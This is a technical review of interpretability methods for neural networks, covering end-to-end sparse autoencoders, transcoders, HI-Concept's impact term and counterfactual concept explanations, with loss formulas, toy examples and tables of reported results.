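$$\mathrm{KL} + \phi \lVert s \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k} \lVert \hat z^{(k)} - z^{(k)} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $k$ runs over the $n$ later layers. With this term, errors in the later layers were close to the standard SAE's, and the number of active features stayed much lower. The features were also at least as readable as the standard SAE's, judging by automated scores.

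Matching the later layers also made features more consistent across random seeds. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different seeds learned quite different features, although both reproduced the predictions about equally well. Two SAEs that matched later layers learned similar features, as did two standard SAEs. Many sets of features can evidently produce the same output, so reproducing the predictions well doesn't show that an SAE has found the set the model uses. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove this either, since two runs can share the same bias.

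Concepts can reproduce every layer's output and still misrepresent how the layer computes it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each input entry separately. The same vector, with a 1 in each of its first three entries, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this whole vector and produced the whole answer, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The output was right, but changing one of the three entries would affect all three outputs in the transcoder and only one in the layer.

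*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) finds a related problem in transcoders that can write to several later layers at once. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoders represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts that produced the same behavior.

Olah suggests matching the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Comparing the two Jacobians along random directions reduces the computation needed. In his example, this removed the false feature. He presents the result as preliminary and warns that a transcoder could reduce the penalty without a real improvement, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. In real models, a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that take part in several features blur the Jacobian. The method also tests only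 small changes, whereas an ablation removes a concept entirely.

### Shorter training and gradients

End-to-end training is slow because it has to run the language model and can't reuse stored hidden states in random order. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE on reconstruction as usual and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a small share of the total. The loss for this stage is

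$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big),$$

with $\alpha$ reset at every batch so that both terms contribute equally. Without the adjustment, one term could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the other. The same adjustment might spare FACE its search over $\lambda$.

The short stage closed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time when at least 40 features were active per token. With 20 active features, it did worse. Karvonen also tried training on the KL divergence without the reconstruction term. This made the reconstruction much worse without improving the predictions, which is a good reason to keep both terms.

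Adjusting the SAE's weights in only two directions per weight matrix gave more than half of the improvement. An SAE with tens of thousands of features apparently contains most of the information that the head uses, so training only has to make the SAE's output more accurate. That wasn't true of the much smaller concept sets that Kůr and colleagues fitted to ResNet-50, where retraining the map from scores to outputs hardly helped.

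Another approach keeps the reconstruction loss but changes which features can take part. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the effect of changing a hidden state can differ by a factor of up to 1,000 between directions, even if the size of the change is the same. Their gradient SAE has a TopK rule that takes this into account. If $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$ before selection, $u_i$ its direction and $\ell$ the language model's loss, the SAE keeps the $K$ features with the largest values of

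$$a_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|u_i \cdot \nabla \ell(z)|\big).$$

The product $a_i\,|u_i \cdot \nabla \ell(z)|$ estimates how much the loss would change if someone removed the feature, so the rule includes a rough ablation test. On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs preserved the predictions slightly better than ordinary TopK SAEs. Adding a feature's direction to the hidden state raised the probability of the feature's associated words over five times as much on average with gradient SAEs as with TopK SAEs. The strongest features had similar effects in both kinds of SAE, but the gradient SAE had fewer features with no effect. Human raters found the two kinds about equally readable.

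However, the loss depends on the actual next word. The choice of features for a text therefore uses information that the language model doesn't have when it predicts that word, much like the leakage in concept bottleneck models. For a classifier, using the gradient of the predicted class's logit would avoid this.

### Same prediction, different response to removal

Output matching compares two predictions before any concept is removed. An explanation must also be right about the effect of removing one, and matching outputs doesn't guarantee this. Consider the classifier that rates a review negative if the acting or the directing is bad. Suppose every negative review complains about both, so the hidden state (acting, directing) is either (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the head outputs the larger entry. An explanation with "acting" as its only concept rebuilds (1, 1) as (1, 0), and its predictions still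 match the classifier's on every review.

| Hidden state | Output | Output without "acting" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuilt, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Ablating "acting" in the rebuilt network suggests that the classifier depends entirely on the acting, but removing "acting" from the original network changes nothing. A reconstruction term would penalize the loss of "directing", but a sparsity penalty favors dropping it, since one concept incurs a smaller penalty than two. Matching later layers wouldn't help if the next layer already computes the larger of the two entries, because that layer's outputs are the same in both networks.

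Perfect reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either. FACE's loss depends on the scores and directions only through their product $SU$, and different concepts can have the same product. Suppose that the head computes the logit $z_1 - z_2$ and that $z_1$ is never smaller than $z_2$. Here are two explanations of the hidden state (3, 1), both with a concept that someone has named "grass":

| Directions | Scores | Logit before | Logit without "grass" |
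|---|---|---|---|
| other (1, 0), grass (0, 1) | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| other (1, 0), grass (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

The "grass" score is $z_2$ in both explanations, so the same images score highest and people would give the concept the same name. Both explanations reconstruct every hidden state exactly and have a KL divergence of zero, so no value of $\lambda$ could make FACE favor one over the other. Yet removing "grass" raises the logit by 1 in one explanation and has no effect in the other.

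For photographs of people with gray hair, CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. The KL term can't establish that, but darkening the hair in the photographs would test it directly.

They also argue that a small KL divergence keeps the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, in a range where it is almost linear, so probabilities should respond predictably to changes in the concepts. But the divergence compares predictions at two points and doesn't limit how sharply the softmax curves around them. In the earlier example, two concepts each add 4 to a logit difference. If the reconstruction is perfect, the KL divergence is zero. A linear approximation then predicts that removing one concept lowers the probability by 0.13 percentage points, but the actual drop is 1.8 points.

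In FACE's experiments, the head only averages over locations and applies a linear layer, so the logits are exactly linear in the concept scores, apart from a constant. Removing a concept therefore changes the logits by the same amount whether one starts from the original hidden state or the rebuilt one. This is true for any $\lambda$, however poor the reconstruction, so it is not due to the KL term.

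Experiments on end-to-end SAEs also suggest that training to match predictions doesn't by itself produce more influential features. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed hidden states along the directions of features that were inactive in the text and measured the change in the prediction. Features from end-to-end SAEs had less effect than those from standard SAEs. Matching later layers narrowed the gap but didn't make the features more influential than those from standard SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, and so include many that affect the model less. Because they added inactive features rather than removing active ones, the result is only indirect evidence about ablation.

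Karvonen found something similar on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. End-to-end SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as standard ones but scored notably lower on several tests, including two that remove the features for a concept and check how a classifier responds. These classifiers are separate from the language model's own output, so the lower scores don't prove that the features are less faithful. Karvonen considers it possible that end-to-end features follow the model's computation more closely, and are harder to disentangle because the computation itself is hard to disentangle.

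A direct check is to make the same removal in both networks. With a linear decoder, concept $j$ contributes $s_j u_j$ to the hidden state, and the mismatch is

$$E\,\big\lVert\, [g(z) - g(z - s_j u_j)] \;-\; [g(\hat z) - g(\hat z - s_j u_j)] \,\big\rVert .$$

In the film review, the mismatch for "acting" is 1 whenever both complaints are present, which is as large as the effect itself, so any ablation result would describe only the rebuilt network. The mismatch is zero for both "grass" explanations, because each correctly describes how the head responds to its own direction. Choosing between them would require removing the grass from the photographs and checking whether the logit rises.

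## Training concepts to have impact on the prediction

Output matching never removes a concept, so it can't distinguish a concept that the head relies on from one that merely occurs alongside it. Zhao and colleagues built HI-Concept (High-Impact Concepts) on ConceptSHAP, adding an impact term that rewards concepts whose ablation changes the prediction.

### Scores, decoder and losses

As in ConceptSHAP, concept $i$ has a direction $c_i$ and a score $s_i = c_i \cdot z$, which becomes zero if it falls below a threshold $\beta$. In the 2023 preprint, Zhao and colleagues scale both vectors to length 1, so a score can't exceed 1 and a concept can't gain influence just by growing longer. They use ten concepts and set the threshold $\beta$ to 0.1. A small neural network with two layers serves as the decoder $D$. It rebuilds the hidden state as $\hat z = D(s)$, and the classifier's own head $g$ turns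 that into class probabilities $q$. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{out}} &= -\sum_b p_b \log q_b \\
L_{\text{reg}} &= -R(c) \\
L_{\text{enc}} &= \frac{1}{d}\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 \\
L_{\text{imp}} &= -\sum_{i \in S}\sum_x \big|\, g(D(s_{-i})) - g(D(s)) \,\big|
\end{aligned}$$

$$L = L_{\text{out}} + L_{\text{reg}} + \lambda_e L_{\text{enc}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{imp}}$$

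$L_{\text{out}}$ is the output-matching term, where $p_b$ is the original probability of class $b$. $L_{\text{reg}}$ is ConceptSHAP's regularizer $R$ with the sign reversed, so $\lambda_1$ still rewards concepts close to real examples and $\lambda_2$ still penalizes similar directions.

$L_{\text{enc}}$ penalizes error in reconstructing a hidden state with $d$ entries. Zhao and colleagues include it so that the decoder builds a realistic hidden state from the concepts. Without it, the decoder could produce any vector that gives the right prediction, and removing a concept from such a vector would mean little.

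$L_{\text{imp}}$ is the impact term, $S$ is the set of concepts selected for removal, and $s_{-i}$ is the list of scores with $s_i$ set to zero. Because of the minus sign, a larger change in the prediction lowers the loss. The recommended weights are $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_e = 1$, which leaves only $\lambda_c$ to tune. Zhao and colleagues used $\lambda_c = 1$ everywhere except for BERT on film reviews, where they used 3.

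### One step of the impact term

Take the review that calls a film "a hot mess", and suppose the concepts already have names. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the scores, for example 0.6 for "directing", 0.4 for "acting", 0.2 for "weather" and 0 for the rest.
2. Rebuild the hidden state from all the scores and run the head, which gives a 90% probability of a negative rating.
3. Select some concepts for removal, say "directing" and "weather".
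4. Set each one's score to zero in turn and run the decoder and the head again. The probability is 60% without "directing" and 90% without "weather".
5. Add up the absolute changes, here 0.30 and 0, over all reviews in the batch, and subtract the weighted total from the loss.
6. Compute the gradient and adjust the concept directions.

The gradient shows which concepts can benefit. Write $q(s_i)$ for the predicted probability as a function of concept $i$'s score, with everything else fixed. If the score is above the threshold, and ignoring the scaling to length 1,

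$$\frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\,\big|q(s_i) - q(0)\big| = \operatorname{sign}\big(q(s_i) - q(0)\big)\; q'(s_i)\; z .$$

When the probability rises or falls steadily with the score, the sign and the slope $q'(s_i)$ agree, and the step turns $c_i$ toward $z$. So "directing" turns toward the hidden states of reviews in which it is already active, especially those whose prediction is sensitive to it. The step does not move "weather", because the slope is zero. The impact term can strengthen a concept that has some effect, but it gives an unused concept no direction in which to improve. This may be why some HI-Concept concepts still have almost no effect after training.

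The paper is inconsistent about which concepts to remove. In the main text, training removes the concept most similar to the input. The appendix instead recommends removing each concept at random with probability 0.2, and warns that always removing the strongest one can make the impact very uneven. A feedback loop would explain this, since a concept that is removed often is also rewarded often, which raises its score and makes it more likely to be removed again. The preprint also contains both descriptions, and notes that random removal worked best. It's unclear which method produced the results.

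### A delayed start

Training omits the impact term for the first 50 of 100 passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues found that training on all the goals at once usually gave low recovery accuracy, because the goals conflict. A decoder that spreads information over several concepts can recover predictions reliably, but removing any single concept then has little effect on the prediction. The impact term favors concepts whose individual removal has a large effect.

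When training with the impact term begins, Zhao and colleagues freeze everything except the concept directions so that the decoder can still reconstruct. The impact term can then change which inputs activate a concept and how strongly, but not how the decoder uses the resulting score.

They also exempt the last concept from the impact term. This "context concept" can hold general information that the decoder needs to rebuild a hidden state. Without it, the other concepts would have to carry that information as well as influence the prediction. The context concept is left out when the explanation is used.

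The extra runs of the head add little time. For BERT, training took 227 seconds on film reviews, compared with 199 for ConceptSHAP, and 2,242 seconds on news articles, compared with 1,750.

### Shapes that appear together

To control the correlation between shapes when testing the method, Zhao and colleagues adapted Yeh and colleagues' artificial images, in which only five of the 15 shapes affect the labels. They paired each of these five with an irrelevant shape, and paired that shape with a second irrelevant one. The two shapes in a pair are either both present or both absent with a probability of 50%, 65% or 75%, which gives a correlation of 0, 0.3 or 0.5.

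The table gives ConceptSHAP's results to the left of each arrow and HI-Concept's to the right. "Accuracy change" is the average change in recovery accuracy when one concept is removed.

| Correlation | Recovery accuracy | Mean probability change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% → 98.4% | 0.070 → 0.102 | 6.1% → 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 99.7% → 99.3% | 0.038 → 0.084 | 3.5% → 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.3% → 98.9% | 0.069 → 0.123 | 6.0% → 12.2% |

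Zhao and colleagues conclude that HI-Concept's advantage grows with the correlation. But the gap in accuracy change is 3.3 percentage points at both of the lower correlation levels and 6.2 at the highest. Three levels with one random seed each are too few to establish a trend, especially since ConceptSHAP's results dip at the middle level for no obvious reason.

The row with zero correlation is more informative. There are no correlated shapes to mistake for causes, yet HI-Concept still has about one and a half times the impact of ConceptSHAP, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than separating causes from correlates. Because the five relevant shapes are known, this dataset would also have allowed a direct test of how many concepts matched them, but the reported scores cover only recovery and impact.

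### Film reviews and news

The text experiments used IMDB film reviews and AG-News articles. The classifiers were a small transformer trained from scratch, BERT, T5, and Llama-7B with examples in its prompt. The arrows again go from ConceptSHAP to HI-Concept.

| Dataset and model | Recovery accuracy | Mean probability change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, small transformer | 84.36% → 88.78% | 0.031 → 0.150 | 1.30% → 11.06% |
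| IMDB, BERT | 95.84% → 92.97% | 0.050 → 0.099 | 0.06% → 8.99% |
| IMDB, T5 | 0.00% → 99.50% | 0.000 → 0.153 | 20.21% → 62.47% |
| IMDB, Llama-7B | 18.83% → 87.87% | 0.005 → 0.042 | 1.60% → 28.69% |
| AG-News, small transformer | 73.01% → 99.50% | 0.000 → 0.046 | 0.00% → 7.12% |
| AG-News, BERT | 93.46% → 99.90% | 0.025 → 0.058 | 4.44% → 10.54% |
| AG-News, T5 | 0.00% → 99.46% | 0.000 → 0.075 | 0.01% → 72.37% |
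| AG-News, Llama-7B | 17.01% → 81.52% | 0.002 → 0.039 | 2.83% → 27.79% |

HI-Concept had the larger impact in every row and the higher recovery accuracy in all but one. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where recovery accuracy fell from 95.84% to 92.97%, meaning that predictions changed for about 70 more of the 2,500 test reviews. PCA, k-means and a variational autoencoder also recovered more predictions than HI-Concept in that row. This run used $\lambda_c = 3$, and Zhao and colleagues note that a higher weight usually increases impact and lowers recovery.

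The largest improvements are the hardest to interpret. On AG-News with Llama-7B, removing a concept changed recovery accuracy by 2.83 points for ConceptSHAP and 27.79 points for HI-Concept. But ConceptSHAP recovered only 17% of the predictions, so its concepts had few correct predictions to disrupt. PCA is a better comparison because it recovered 85% of Llama's predictions, slightly more than HI-Concept. Removing one of its components changed accuracy by 0.03 points. ConceptSHAP's result for T5 on IMDB is also doubtful, because the preprint gives a recovery accuracy of 60.20% instead of 0% but the same accuracy change.

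Because T5 can answer with any word, Zhao and colleagues kept the probabilities of the class names and added up the rest as "Other". They also ran an insertion test, which starts with no concepts and adds them in order of importance. They report that only HI-Concept improved gradually for every model. For T5 on AG-News, however, recovery accuracy was 0% with the five most important concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven.

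A model that always named the same topic would be right about 25% of the time, so an accuracy of 0% suggests that T5 was answering "Other". Removing a concept may have stopped it from naming any topic, whatever the article was about. In that case, the 72-point accuracy change would measure general damage to the hidden state rather than the effect of a particular reason.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test for such damage in a toy network with known features. The test activates one feature, removes the matching concept, and divides the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other features' outputs. A ratio near 1 means the removal affected the target feature about as much as the others. For T5, a similar test could remove a sports concept and compare how much the probability of "Sports" falls on sports articles with how much the probability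 of the right answer falls on other articles.

### What each loss contributes

Zhao and colleagues also trained the BERT explanation with one loss missing at a time. The dataset is IMDB in the table's caption but AG-News in the text, and the numbers in the last row match the AG-News results.

| Version | Recovery accuracy | Mean probability change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reconstruction loss | 93.46% | 0.028 | 6.11% |
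| Without output matching | 68.00% | 0.035 | 17.41% |
| Without regularizer | 95.76% | 0.041 | 6.23% |
| Without impact term | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95% |
| All four | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54% |

The impact term increased the accuracy change from 2.95% to 10.54%, while recovery accuracy fell by only 0.02 points, or one or two of the 7,600 test articles. This is the clearest evidence that the term works as intended, though it comes from a single seed. The reconstruction loss seems to explain HI-Concept's better recovery, since without it recovery accuracy was 93.46%, the same as ConceptSHAP's.

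The version without output matching had the highest accuracy change, 17.41%, but recovered only 68% of the predictions. An explanation can therefore score higher on impact even when it recovers fewer of the model's predictions.

### Impact that comes from the decoder

The impact term measures how the head responds to a rebuilt hidden state, so a decoder can create an effect that the original network doesn't have. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, which the head uses as the logit of a positive rating. In some review it is 4, and two concepts that always occur together both have a score of 1. Here are two decoders that rebuild the 4 exactly:

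| Decoder | All concepts | Without concept 1 | Without concept 2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2s_1 + 2s_2$ | 98.2% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 10 points |
| $12s_1 - 8s_2$ | 98.2% | 0.03% | 100.0% | 50 points |

Both rows have perfect reconstruction and output matching, but the impact term strongly favors the lower row, whose weights are large and cancel out. Freezing the decoder keeps the impact term from pushing it toward such weights. However, no loss in the first half of training depends on what the decoder does when a concept is missing, so the decoder can still learn them. The concept directions can later move to exploit whatever sensitivity the decoder has.

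One remedy is to ablate concepts in the original hidden state. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this by adding the original reconstruction error back after the ablation:

$$z' = z + D(s_{-i}) - D(s).$$

But the edit still depends on the decoder. In the example, the reconstruction error is zero, so adding it back doesn't make the $12s_1 - 8s_2$ decoder look any less impressive.

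*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also edits the original hidden state without decoding it. It subtracts everything that lies along the concept's direction:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot \hat c_i)\,\hat c_i ,$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the direction scaled to length 1. In the example this leaves a logit of 0 and a probability of 50% whichever decoder is in use. If a concept has a large effect through the decoder and hardly any in this direct edit, the decoder is the likely source of the effect. The direct edit has a weakness of its own, since it also removes whatever other concepts contribute along the same direction.

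Kumar and Ahuja raise another objection to complicated decoders, arguing that some reported gains in faithfulness come from an overly complex model between the concepts and the prediction. They add that this makes the explanation harder to understand, and that nobody measures how much harder. HI-Concept's two-layer decoder is open to this objection, because a list of concepts and their average effects doesn't show a user how the decoder combines them.

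### Testing with the quantity that was trained

HI-Concept's main measure, the mean probability change, is the impact term from its training objective computed on test data, and the accuracy change is closely related to it. A high score on new inputs shows that the training succeeded and generalized, but not that impact is the right objective. Le Bail and colleagues, who later compared five methods on seven language models, considered HI-Concept's lead in impact unsurprising because the method is trained for it. The insertion test and Zhao and colleagues' small user study, in which people predicted a classifier's decisions, are somewhat more independent of the training objective.

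Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, take more care to separate training from evaluation. Their CCW-Net keeps the trained network's encoder and adds a layer of concepts and a new head. People label the training inputs with the concepts. In one task, a plane follows another, and the concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". CCW-Net represents each concept as a vector whose length says whether the concept is present. Like HI-Concept, it learns to predict first and adds its causal losses later:

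| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Any change in the output after replacing an absent concept's vector with one that marks it as present |
| Sufficiency | A gap between the expert's action and the sum of the present concepts' separate contributions |
| Independence | A gap between the effect of all concepts together and the sum of their separate effects |
| Presence | A present concept whose contribution falls short of an equal share |

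The necessity loss is odd. If contributions add up, inserting "dive" while the plane climbs should change the command by the usual contribution of "dive", but the loss penalizes this change. Necessity and independence are compatible only if the "dive" vectors generated for a climbing plane have no effect on the command.

For the evaluation, Rountree and colleagues take two groups of test inputs that differ in one choice, such as climbing or diving, and match similar inputs. They then mix concept vectors from the two groups and measure how much each vector moves the output as it switches from one group to the other. Among concepts whose label stays the same during the switch, the score is the share of the movement that comes from those labelled as present, since absent concepts should contribute nothing. The evaluation doesn't set any concept to zero or use the model that generates vectors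 in training.

| Task | Earlier design | CCW-Net without causal losses | CCW-Net with causal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Driving game | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

The earlier design, CW-Net, predicted the concepts accurately but scored no better than if the effect had been spread evenly over all of them. Most of CCW-Net's improvement over it came from the architecture, in which an absent concept's vector is almost zero. The causal losses added 6.4 points for the aircraft and 2.3 for the driving game, where the confidence intervals overlap. They helped more in the driving game when each concept had 16 numbers, raising the share from 63.5% to 75.3%. With a single number per concept, the share reached 87.5% without any causal loss, so simplifying the representation helped more than adding the losses.

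CCW-Net also imitated the original driving policy less precisely than CW-Net, with a mean squared error of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015, although both completed the track. Because CCW-Net has a new head, the effects of its concepts apply to the new model, not the original, whereas HI-Concept at least tests its concepts on the original head.

### A reward for deciding everything

Maximizing impact can favor label-tracking concepts, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a classifier rates a review positive with a probability of 95%, and the probability would be 5% without any of the reasons for that rating. If the reasons contribute equally to the logit, the reward depends on how many there are:

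| Number of reasons | Change when one is removed | Sum over all reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

An explanation that attributes the whole decision to one concept scores almost twice as high as one that correctly lists five reasons. The gradient has a similar effect because it turns a concept toward the hidden states in which it is already active, and near the last layer, hidden states from the same class tend to lie close together. A concept that starts as one reason for a class could therefore drift toward representing the whole class.

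Along with the reconstruction loss, the regularizer partly counteracts this by discouraging several concepts from pointing in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues say that HI-Concept only encourages high impact and that people shouldn't treat its explanations as ground truth.

CCW-Net's presence loss avoids an unlimited reward. Let $\Delta$ be the effect of switching on all concepts from zero, $\Delta_j$ the effect of switching on concept $j$ alone, and $m$ the number of concepts present. The loss for a present concept is

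$$\max\!\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{m}\lVert \Delta \rVert - \lVert \Delta_j \rVert\right)^2 .$$

This loss doesn't reward a concept for exceeding an equal share. In the driving game with 16 numbers per concept, using this loss alone raised the present concepts' share of the effect from 63.5% to 71.9%. The necessity loss alone raised it to 77.2%, slightly more than all four losses together. Limiting the influence of absent concepts thus worked at least as well as requiring influence from present ones. A floor of this kind still has a drawback, because real reasons needn't be equally important.

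*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also changes concepts at random during training, but penalizes the error that remains afterwards instead of rewarding change. This works because people have labelled the inputs with the correct answers. HI-Concept has no such target because nobody knows what the classifier should predict once "directing" is removed, so its impact term rewards any change, including one in the wrong direction.

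### Causes that can replace each other

When a review mentions both bad acting and bad directing, and either is enough for a negative rating, ablating one concept at a time leaves the prediction unchanged and misses both causes. During training, the impact term therefore rewards neither concept. It would favor merging them into one "complaint" concept, whose removal does flip the prediction. If those complaints are the only reasons for a negative rating, the merged concept duplicates the prediction.

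Random removal could reduce the problem if it removed several concepts together. Zhao and colleagues describe removing a set of concepts, but their formula sums the effects of removing one concept at a time. Even with joint removal, removing each concept with probability 0.2 would remove two particular concepts together in only 4% of cases.

Redundancy depends on the concepts as well as on the network. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took SAE features that are active on a single word or word piece and deleted them one at a time in six language models. This lowered the logit of the matching token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But with the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the token's rank among possible next tokens changed by no more than a factor of two in 96% to 98% of cases. Features from two other families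 were much harder to replace. An impact term based on the logit would have rewarded many of the LlamaScope features, but one based on the top prediction might not have.

Removing a whole group of features gives clearer evidence of their effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* selected features that seemed to help a language model learn a task from examples in its prompt, and ablated them together. Accuracy fell by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. Removing control groups of the same size and similar activity reduced accuracy less. An impact term could use the same comparison and reward a group only for its effect beyond that of a random group, so general damage would not be rewarded.

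### Concepts that cause one another

Zhao and colleagues assume that no concept causes another, because the concept directions all exist together in the same hidden state. This is reasonable as a claim about the network's computation, because the scores all come from one layer and changing one doesn't alter the others before the head runs.

Assuming that one concept can change without affecting the others is less reasonable for the properties that the concepts stand for. A bad director can get bad performances out of good actors. With better directing, the acting might have improved too, and the review would have complained about neither. Removing "directing" from the hidden state doesn't change the "acting" score, so the drop from 90% to 60% captures only the direct effect. A user who wants to know how the classifier would rate a better-directed film needs the total effect, which could be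 larger.

Bjøru and colleagues handle this with an explicit causal graph of the concepts, so that changing one concept also changes those that depend on it. Their method can answer the user's question, but it needs a reliable graph of how the properties influence one another in the world, and automatically discovered concepts don't come with one.

Rountree and colleagues need no such graph. They split the total effect into one part per concept and a remainder for interactions:

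$$\text{total effect} = \sum_j \text{effect through concept } j + \text{interaction}.$$

This lets the concepts depend on one another without specifying how, but it doesn't show whether the directing changed the acting or the other way round.

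## Learning concepts from contrasting inputs and counterfactuals

The impact term rewards a concept whenever removing it changes the prediction, even if no real change in the input would have that effect. Contrasting inputs show how the prediction should change. If two film reviews differ only in what they say about the acting, the difference between their hidden states shows how the network represents acting, and the difference between the two predictions shows how much acting affects the output.

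### Two concepts that always occur together

Suppose every review in a dataset complains about both the acting and the directing, or about neither. The hidden state is (1, 1) with the complaints and (0, 0) without them, and the head gives a negative rating the logit $4z_1 - 2$. The probability of a negative rating is then 88% with the complaints and 12% without. Two different networks fit these facts:

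| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Entry that records acting | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
| Entry that records directing | $z_2$ | $z_1$ |
| What the rating depends on | Acting | Directing |
| Hidden state if the review praises the acting but not the directing | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Probability of a negative rating for that review | 12% | 88% |

On every review in the dataset, the two networks have the same hidden states and the same predictions. A method that uses only these must give both networks the same explanation, so it can't identify which one relies on acting. Ablation shows that $z_1$ matters and $z_2$ doesn't. But the same reviews score highest on both entries, so nobody can tell which entry to call "acting", even with more reviews of the same kind.

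One edited review answers the question. We start with a review that has both complaints, replace the complaint about the acting with praise, and run the network again. The change in the hidden state gives the direction for acting. If the two contributions add up, the rest of (1, 1) is the direction for directing. However, the edit must change nothing else, and it produces a kind of review that was not in the training data.

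### Learning from rewritten texts

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, avoided such edits because software could not yet write them reliably. They used a causal graph to help choose additional training tasks that make BERT's hidden states uninformative about one concept. They then estimated the concept's effect by comparing predictions with and without it. The method can remove a concept such as service quality, but it can't change its value from bad to good.

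Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a copy of the classifier to predict the effect of such a change. The original classifier $N$ stays fixed, and the copy $P$ starts with the same weights. Their data come from CEBaB, a test set of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept at a time, such as food or service. One training step works like this:

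1. Take a review $x$ that complains about the service and a rewritten version $x'$ that praises it.
2. Take another review $x''$ that praises the service and may differ from $x$ in every other way.
3. Run $P$ on $x''$ and copy the part of its hidden state reserved for service.
4. Run $P$ on $x$ with this part pasted in.
5. Penalize any difference between the result and the prediction of $N$ for $x'$.

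$P$ never receives $x'$ as an input in this step, so the pasted part is its only clue that the service has changed. Training therefore pushes $P$ to store information about service there. With CE for cross-entropy, the full loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(N(x), P(x)\big) + 3\,\mathrm{CE}\big(N(x'), P_{\text{service} \leftarrow x''}(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(\text{label}, r(x)\big).$$

The first term is ordinary output matching. In the last term, a small network $r$ predicts the concept's label from the reserved part, which for BERT is 192 numbers per concept. A simpler version of the method adds a marker to the review to describe the change and does not modify the hidden state.

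Not every dataset has rewritten texts, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairs of existing reviews whose labels differ in only one concept. This gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual change in the classifier's five output scores, one for each star rating. Lower is better, and the actual change always comes from a human edit. The table shows the errors that Wu and colleagues report for the version that changes hidden states:

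| Classifier | Best earlier method | Proxy, existing reviews | Proxy, human edits | GPT-3 rewriting, human edits as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

For BERT, using a random training review in place of the rewritten one gives an error of 0.84. The proxy roughly halves this error with human edits, but the remaining error is still substantial. A simpler method, which predicts the concept labels and then the rating, hardly improved with the same extra reviews, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. Even the results for existing reviews depend a little on human edits, because Wu and colleagues used the error on edited development reviews to decide when to stop training.

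In the last column, GPT-3 rewrites the review and the original classifier rates the result. This performed about as well as the proxy. Current language models write far better than GPT-3, so rewriting the input is probably the better option now when the cost is acceptable. It also tests the original classifier directly.

The proxy predicts how the original classifier would respond to a change in the text, but it doesn't show how the original represents the concept of service. The loss uses only the original's outputs, so the two networks can store the concept in different places. This matters less if the proxy replaces the original. After training on human edits, the BERT proxy had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the original. The proxy's error was 0.38 when explaining its own predictions and 0.45 when explaining the original's.

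Later methods also train a second model to explain the first. *DiConStruct* trains one to approximate a classifier's predictions and explain them with a causal model over concepts. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the same kind of hidden-state swap in training to produce ordinary-language explanations of classifiers that take more than one type of input.

### Behaviors instead of rewritten texts

Using rewritten texts requires choosing the concepts in advance. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's behavior to find them. They sort a language model's outputs into a few classes, by hand or by clustering the model's probabilities, and look for concepts that must change for the output to move from one class to another.

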